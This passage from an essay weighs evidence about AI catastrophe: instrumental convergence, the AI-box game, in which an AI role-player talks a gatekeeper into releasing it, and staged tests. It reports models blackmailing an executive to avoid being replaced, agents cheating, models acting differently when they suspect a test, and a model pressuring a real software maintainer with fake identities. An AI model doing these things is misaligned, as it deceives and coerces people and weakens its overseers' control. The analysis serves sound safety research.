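The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow (2024) used decision theory to test the general claim, asking how a rational agent with randomly picked desires would tend to choose. He found that it would tend to leave less to chance, preserve its desires and keep its options open, but he found no such tendency towards the other means on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources. According to AI Frontiers, he concluded that instrumental convergence contains "grains of truth" but that people vastly overstate the case for calling catastrophe the default.

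Gallow's result weakens step 4, which is about most goals. It barely weakens the case of the paperclip maximizer itself, which can always use more metal. Real AI systems also don't get their goals by random draw. Training might produce goals that are milder or more ambitious than randomly chosen ones, and we can't determine which from Gallow's calculation.

### What existing models do

According to a May 2025 essay in AI Frontiers, large language models don't appear to be maximizers of any kind. They learn by imitating human text, so their goals should be roughly human too, and they became good at reasoning without becoming single-minded. The essay adds that it is hard to imagine Claude 4 or GPT-5 neurotically recounting paperclips while consuming the world, but this is an appeal to intuition, much like the paperclip story itself. The observation about imitation is better evidence against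 step 8, because it shows that at least one way of building capable AI doesn't automatically produce a maximizer.

The essay includes a caveat about reasoning models, which go through a second phase of training that rewards them for correct answers to problems a computer can check. This resembles the training of AlphaZero, a program that mastered board games with strategies people found alien. Reasoning models may therefore drift away from human-like goals, so the behavior of models trained only to imitate people is weak evidence of how reasoning models will behave.

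Grace makes a similar argument about learned values. Yudkowsky warned that leaving one thing, such as boredom, out of a machine's values could ruin the future. She compares this to leaving the nose off a face. A child drawing from memory might do that, but programs that learn from photographs almost never do. She allows an exception for a system that only pretends to share its makers' goals during training, because its real goals could be almost anything.

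*SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) put dilemmas from science fiction to language models, including some about paperclips, and compared their answers with human judgments. Good answers are evidence that a model knows what people would want, but both sides of the dispute between Loosemore and Yudkowsky already expect a capable AI to know that. The benchmark tested only what models said, so it can't show whether a model would act on its answers.

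Gray Swan, a security company, did test conduct. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests launched in December 2026, reports how often AI agents cheated across 25 scenarios. The rates range from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. This is some evidence for step 3, because it shows that developers can build systems that pursue a task in ways nobody wanted. The wide range suggests that capable models don't inevitably cheat often. But a model can cheat on a task without having a long-term goal, and the figures don't show whether any model would gather resources or resist being switched off to reach a goal.

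### From a story to a forecast

Each premise may look plausible while the whole story is improbable. The numbers below are illustrations, not estimates.

| Invented case | Calculation | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| One story with five independent premises, each 80% likely | 0.8^5 | 33% |
| One story with five independent premises, each 50% likely | 0.5^5 | 3% |
| Ten independent routes to disaster, each 3% likely | 1 − 0.97^10 | 26% |

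A detailed story can therefore be very unlikely even though the general risk is considerable. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of Loosemore's paper made much the same point, writing that Yudkowsky's scenarios are "merely illustrative" and that people can probably guard against any particular failure, but there will be too many for anyone to think of them all.

The last row depends heavily on the routes being independent. Suppose all ten routes require the same unlikely event, which has a probability of 5%, and each then has a 60% chance of leading to disaster. Each route still has a 3% chance of ending in disaster, but the chance that at least one does is only about 5%. Within a single story, dependence can instead raise the probability of disaster, since a machine that has outwitted its builders is more likely to defeat everyone else. Anyone who multiplies probabilities must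 therefore estimate each premise assuming the earlier ones are true. Grace thinks enough of her doubts could resolve badly to make the risk a reasonable concern, but she doesn't see how anyone could find disaster overwhelmingly likely.

*Dark Speculation* (2025) proposes a way to get better risk estimates. One group writes detailed stories of catastrophe, including what causes each one and what might prevent it. Insurance underwriters then estimate how likely each story is and how much damage it would do, and decision-makers combine the results. The two groups work separately, so the people who find a story gripping don't estimate its risk. This seems a sensible use of invented cases, though the underwriters would have no record of past AI catastrophes to work from.

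Kovařík and colleagues (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, consider the claim that almost any goal will lead to human extinction if an AI pursues it to the extreme. Without taking a position on whether the claim is true, they ask what a mathematical model would need to include to test the arguments for it. They find that each requirement makes the model much more complicated. A simple model in which an AI can't take anything humans need will never show extinction, however dangerous real AI may be. Kovařík and colleagues conclude that current science may be unable to detect the risk even if it is real. This is a reason not to be reassured by simple models, but it isn't evidence that the risk exists.

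### Fears and fictional evidence

Some critics object to using such thought experiments at all. *Will AI really turn us into paperclips?* (2026), an essay by Erik J. Larson in Engelsberg Ideas, states beneath its title that they reveal less about AI than about our own intuitions and fears. One of Larson's examples suggests a reply. At sixteen, Einstein tried to picture what he would see if he kept pace with a ray of light, and the idea eventually led him to special relativity. An idea that begins as a daydream or a fear can still be right, and people have to check it to find out.

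Grace offers one way to check whether fear is replacing an argument, which is to rewrite the case for AI catastrophe with corporations in place of machines. Corporations pursue goals that don't match humanity's and can do far more than any individual, yet few people expect them to end the world. They may be safer because they consist of people, or because they are less intelligent or less single-minded. If so, the argument about AI should include those differences as premises. If nobody can name a difference that matters, the AI version probably seemed more convincing only because machines are scarier.

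Yudkowsky, who warned against fictional evidence, has been accused of using it himself in his dialogue *On Fleshling Safety*. Two robots, Klurl and Trapaucius, argue about whether the primitive "fleshlings" on a distant planet could ever become dangerous. Trapaucius is sure they can't. The fleshlings turn out to be humans, and Klurl's worries prove justified. A critic on LessWrong complained that Klurl is right only because Yudkowsky wrote the ending. Klurl's guesses match life on Earth remarkably well, although his arguments give him no way of knowing so much. A reader may come away thinking the arguments predicted the outcome.

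The best reply is that Klurl mostly argues that Trapaucius is overconfident. He gives examples of what might happen and says that Trapaucius has no right to rule them out. Because the examples come from real human history, readers already know that such things are possible. That is a fair defense of Klurl's modest claim, since one real counterexample refutes "this could never happen". But it doesn't justify a reader in concluding from the dialogue that AI will probably turn out as badly for us as the fleshlings did for the robots.

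## Acting a scenario out: the AI-box experiment and staged tests of AI models

The robots in Yudkowsky's dialogue could do only what he wrote for them. When people act out an invented scenario, its author no longer decides how it ends, and what happens is evidence about whichever parts of the scenario are real. In the AI-box experiment, the two people, what they type, and whether one of them gives in are real, while the AI and the danger are invented. A staged test records what a real AI model does in an invented situation, usually with an invented employer and colleagues.

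### The rules of the AI-box experiment

The experiment grew out of a dispute about "boxing", the proposal to keep a dangerous AI on sealed hardware and let it exchange only text with its makers. Yudkowsky argued that an AI far more intelligent than humans would persuade somebody to release it. His opponents could not imagine anything an AI could say that would make them release it. He offered to play the AI in a private chat of at least two hours, and to pay the gatekeeper $10 if he failed to persuade them to let him out.

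Yudkowsky played the AI against Nathan Russell in March 2002 and against David McFadzean, for $20, that July. Both let him out. The players had agreed in advance only on secrecy and the minimum time. Yudkowsky wrote fuller rules after the second game and says he had voluntarily followed the AI's side of them in both games.

- The AI player may lie, but may not offer or threaten anything outside the game.
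- Only a voluntary release counts. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words does not, and neither does getting internet access within the story.
- The gatekeeper must keep talking for the agreed time, but may refuse for any reason or none, and may drop out of character.
- The gatekeeper decides alone, without friends or a committee, and has the final word on disputes about the rules.
- The AI player decides the results of any test within the story. If the AI hands over a cure for cancer, the gatekeeper can't announce that it killed the patients.
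- Neither player may reveal anything except the outcome, unless both agree.

Some of these rules help the AI and others help the gatekeeper, who can win by typing "no" for two hours. Yudkowsky wanted to find out whether people who were certain they could refuse were right, rather than to design a fair game.

He later reported playing three more games after people began offering him stakes of thousands of dollars. He won the first, lost the next two and then stopped, because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose. His record is therefore three releases in five games.

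The game entered the academic literature almost at once. In his 2003 paper, Bostrom suggested that a superintelligence confined to a text interface might persuade its handlers to release it, and cited Yudkowsky's page as "preliminary experimental evidence". Yudkowsky himself wrote on that page that the results were "strictly anecdotal evidence", even though he sometimes called the game an experiment.

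### The 2015 argument on LessWrong

Mark Friedenbach, who had been running a reading group on Yudkowsky's essays, thought the game was not even that. In *Leaving LessWrong for a more rational life* (2015), he complained that people on LessWrong drew firm conclusions from thought experiments alone. He preferred the way scientists had dealt with asteroids. Once they recognized that impacts were a danger, they worked out what they didn't know and measured it. They found the orbits with telescopes and studied the damage at projectile ranges. He wanted similar work on AI, including experiments on when boxing succeeds.

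In the comments, Friedenbach wrote that "thought experiments are not evidence" and that nobody should change their beliefs because of one. In his view, a thought experiment can reveal that someone is confused, and should then lead to a real experiment. Einstein's imagined scenes made relativity easier to grasp, but observations proved him right. Friedenbach did not know what the AI-box game was testing. He thought it bore no relation to how anyone would develop or control a real AI, and that its rules favored the AI player.

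One commenter replied that raising a hypothesis for consideration "is updating", because nobody can pick a promising hypothesis out of a vast number without first judging it more likely than the rest. Friedenbach answered that choosing a hypothesis to test doesn't make it more likely. At best, the exercise exposes an inconsistency in what a person already believes.

A story can give people good reason to change a probability estimate by pointing out a possibility they had overlooked. Someone who had already considered every possibility would have no such reason. Suppose an engineer lists the ways an AI could leave a sealed computer, such as a network fault or a stolen disk, but never thinks of a colleague letting it out. When somebody mentions this, she has to give it some probability, so her estimate changes even though she has observed nothing new. But the story gives her no basis for choosing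 between 1% and 50%, and Friedenbach was right that she needs data for that.

Another commenter defended the game as an existence proof, a response to people who claimed that no amount of persuasive skill would get an AI released. If a human can sometimes manage it, the commenter argued, we can't dismiss the risk from something much more persuasive. A critic answered with a version in which a coin toss decides whether the AI gets out. Anyone could reject that as a test without having an opinion on whether AIs are hard to confine. This is a fair warning about bad experiments, but the real game, unlike the coin toss, involves a person who had resolved to refuse and then changed their mind.

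### What five games can show

A single genuine release refutes the claim that nobody who has firmly decided to refuse could be talked out of it in a text chat, which is roughly what the first two gatekeepers believed about themselves. Applying this result to a real AI requires another premise, that a superintelligence's greater skill would outweigh the gatekeeper's stronger reasons to refuse. In the game, a gatekeeper who gives in loses a few dollars and knows that no AI will escape, while a real gatekeeper might believe that everyone's life was at stake. But a real AI could also have months in which to try and could offer real benefits. The game doesn't measure the net effect of these differences.

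Three releases in five games also give only a very rough estimate of how often gatekeepers would give in. Suppose the games were independent trials with the same underlying chance of release. Three or more releases would happen only 2.5% of the time if that chance were 14.7%, and three or fewer would happen only 2.5% of the time if it were 94.7%. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about 15% to 95%, a range that includes both gatekeepers usually holding out and gatekeepers nearly always giving in.

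Even this wide interval depends on treating the games as alike, and they were not. Yudkowsky's policy was to play only people who advocated boxing and said they could not imagine being persuaded, but he relaxed it for the later players, who seemed to him merely curious. He won both early games and one of the three later ones, which were played for more money. The difference could easily be luck, because if three releases fell at random among five games, both early games would be among them three times in ten. The results are therefore weak evidence that people hold out better when more money is at stake.

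Secrecy makes the results harder to interpret. Yudkowsky wanted it because people who read how a gatekeeper lost would say that they would never have fallen for that. But it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the same thing could happen with a real AI. A gatekeeper might, for example, have privately wanted the AI to win so that people would take the danger more seriously. A reader of *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, a later player's account on LessWrong, suggested that a trusted third party read the chat and publicly answer a few questions of this sort. The computer scientist Hal Finney had earlier suggested to Yudkowsky that outsiders publicly question the gatekeeper before the game to see how committed they were. Both ideas would make the AI's release more informative while keeping the conversation private.

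Many games also go unreported. Several people who commented on the later account said that they had won as gatekeepers, and one wondered whether such players rarely write about it. Suppose gatekeepers give in once in ten games, and all who give in publish a report, but only one in nine of the others does. Half of the published reports would then describe a release.

The games give better evidence about how well people predict their own resistance. The later account is by a gatekeeper who had thought it impossible to lose to someone of roughly equal ability, then gave in after about four hours. There was no money at stake and the players lived together, so the result is weak evidence about guarding a superintelligence. But the gatekeeper's confidence was misplaced, which matters for the design of any safeguard that depends on a person saying no.

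One commenter suggested looking at prisons, where inmates have strong reasons to talk guards into releasing them and almost always fail. Another replied that escapes are less rare than people suppose. Prison records are at least the right kind of evidence for a forecast, since they include failures as well as successes. But inmates aren't superintelligent, and most guards don't work alone.

### Putting a real model in an invented company

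Staged tests replace the human who plays the AI with an actual model. The best-known example, *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), from the AI company Anthropic, tested 16 models from several developers. Each model played "Alex", an assistant with access to all of a fictional company's email. The emails showed that an executive called Kyle planned to replace Alex that afternoon and was having an affair. The researchers did not tell the model to blackmail anyone, but in the main version they did tell it to serve American interests, while the company was moving towards a more global outlook.

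The researchers deliberately ruled out milder options by writing emails which implied that colleagues had already tried to change Kyle's mind, that the rest of the board could not be reached and that his likely successors agreed with him. They also repeatedly revised the prompts to make two Claude models misbehave more often. They then ran each model 100 times in each version. The table gives blackmail rates for six of the models.

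| Model | Replacement and conflicting goal | Replacement only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | about 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | about 0% | about 0% |

When the researchers removed both the threat and the conflict, no model blackmailed anyone. Varying the scenario this way is Dennett's method of turning the knobs, except that the researchers measured behavior instead of consulting intuitions. The threat of replacement alone was enough to lead some models to blackmail, while GPT-4.1 did so only when it also had a conflicting goal. An explicit instruction not to use personal affairs as leverage reduced Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate from 96% to 37%.

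The figures show that safety training did not reliably prevent blackmail. They do not measure how often models blackmail people at work, because the researchers had searched for a situation that would produce the behavior. The researchers said they knew of no such case in real use. A critic on LessWrong rewrote the emails to make them more realistic and saw blackmail in only one of 30 runs, although the model still resisted its replacement in about half. The results changed greatly when the critic removed an instruction to consider what the situation meant for the model's ability to pursue its goals. That instruction was a hidden premise of the test, much like those in the paperclip story.

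According to The Next Web (2026), Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on this test, after the company wrote new training data. This is good news, but a zero on a well-known test is weaker evidence about situations the developers haven't thought of. IFLScience reports that Anthropic thinks the original behavior most likely came from expectations about AI that the model picked up from science fiction. If so, a film about a murderous computer may help cause such behavior in AI, even though it is still not evidence of what AI will do.

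### Did the model think it was real?

An obvious objection is that the models were only playing along with a story. To check this, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4, in 500 runs, to consider before acting whether it was in a test or in real use.

| What the model stated | Runs | Blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| The situation is real | 107 | 55.1% |
| This is a test | 324 | 6.5% |

In the remaining 69 runs, the model took no position. The result counts against the simplest form of the objection. If a model blackmailed only because it took the scene for fiction, it should have done so more often when it called the scene a test. Anthropic suggests that tests may therefore underestimate misconduct in realistic situations.

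The comparison is weaker than it looks because the researchers did not assign the runs to the two groups. Each run's group depended on what the model wrote. Believing that the situation was real may have made blackmail more likely. But in some runs the model may have followed the plot without much scrutiny, and so both accepted the emails as real and did what the plot seemed to call for. The researchers also acknowledge that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its decision. Separating these explanations would require changing what the model is told and seeing whether its behavior changes.

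Other critics object to how researchers interpret such tests. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, compared research on scheming AI with the ape-language studies of the 1970s. Researchers in those studies taught chimpanzees to sign and believed the animals were forming sentences. Recordings of one chimpanzee, Nim, were later studied and suggested that he was mostly copying his trainers' prompts. Summerfield and colleagues see similar faults in AI research, including overreliance on striking anecdotes, missing control conditions, weak theory and a readiness to describe behavior in human terms.

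The blackmail test holds up fairly well against the first two complaints because it had a hundred runs per model and a control condition in which the blackmail disappeared. The last complaint applies more strongly. Some models wrote that self-preservation was critical, but Anthropic's researchers could not tell how far the behavior came from a drive to survive, from bad reasoning about the company's interests or from suspicion of the set-up. They observed models writing threatening emails, and a wish to survive is one theory of why the models did so.

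Such distinctions tend to disappear in retelling. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), Amanda Gefter examines the historian Yuval Noah Harari's televised account of a test of OpenAI's GPT-4. Harari said the model could not solve a visual puzzle meant to keep out robots, so it hired a human online and claimed to have a vision impairment. Gefter compares this account with transcripts from the Alignment Research Center, which ran the test, and calls the story "wildly misleading". She thinks such tales reveal more about us than about language models. Summaries of the blackmail test can mislead in the same way. "An AI blackmailed a man to avoid being shut down" is accurate, but it leaves out how hard the researchers worked to make blackmail look like the only option.

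### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, a staged test affected people who weren't part of it. AISI was measuring how well models could break into a simulated computer network and retrieve protected data. Internet access was deliberately on, and the usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off. AISI ran the challenge 122 times with several models and found that in ten runs a model had acted against real people or organizations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of those to its model Claude Mythos 5, out of 43 runs. That result is consistent with a true rate of about 10% to 36%. The range is much narrower than five AI-box games allow, but it applies only to this model in this test.

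In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source software project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no real-world harm. The maintainer was in much the same position as Yudkowsky's gatekeepers, except that the AI was real and the maintainer had not agreed to take part. One refusal and one release by a gatekeeper are enough to show that people can either resist such pressure or give in to it.

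In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied the incident for AISI by running simulated copies of the original test. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

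They also changed what the model was told, which the blackmail study had not done. According to AISI (2026), telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. This is evidence against the view that models misbehave in staged tests only because they think the tests are fiction, and would stop if told otherwise. The original incident is even harder to dismiss in this way, because the code Mythos 5 submitted was real, even though the model may have treated the maintainer as a character in an exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to count misconduct as important evidence even when the model describes the situation as simulated in its reasoning.

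The replays don't show for certain what the model believed. They were simulations, so Mythos 5 may not have believed the statement that the target was real. Its answer to a direct question about harm may also differ from what guided it during the attack. The incident doesn't support the more dramatic stories about AI wanting to survive or seize power, since the model was pursuing a task that AISI had given it. That task was to break into computers, and the safeguards were off, so the rate of attacks can't be applied to ordinary use. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it's unclear whether they behave better or are only better at recognizing a test.
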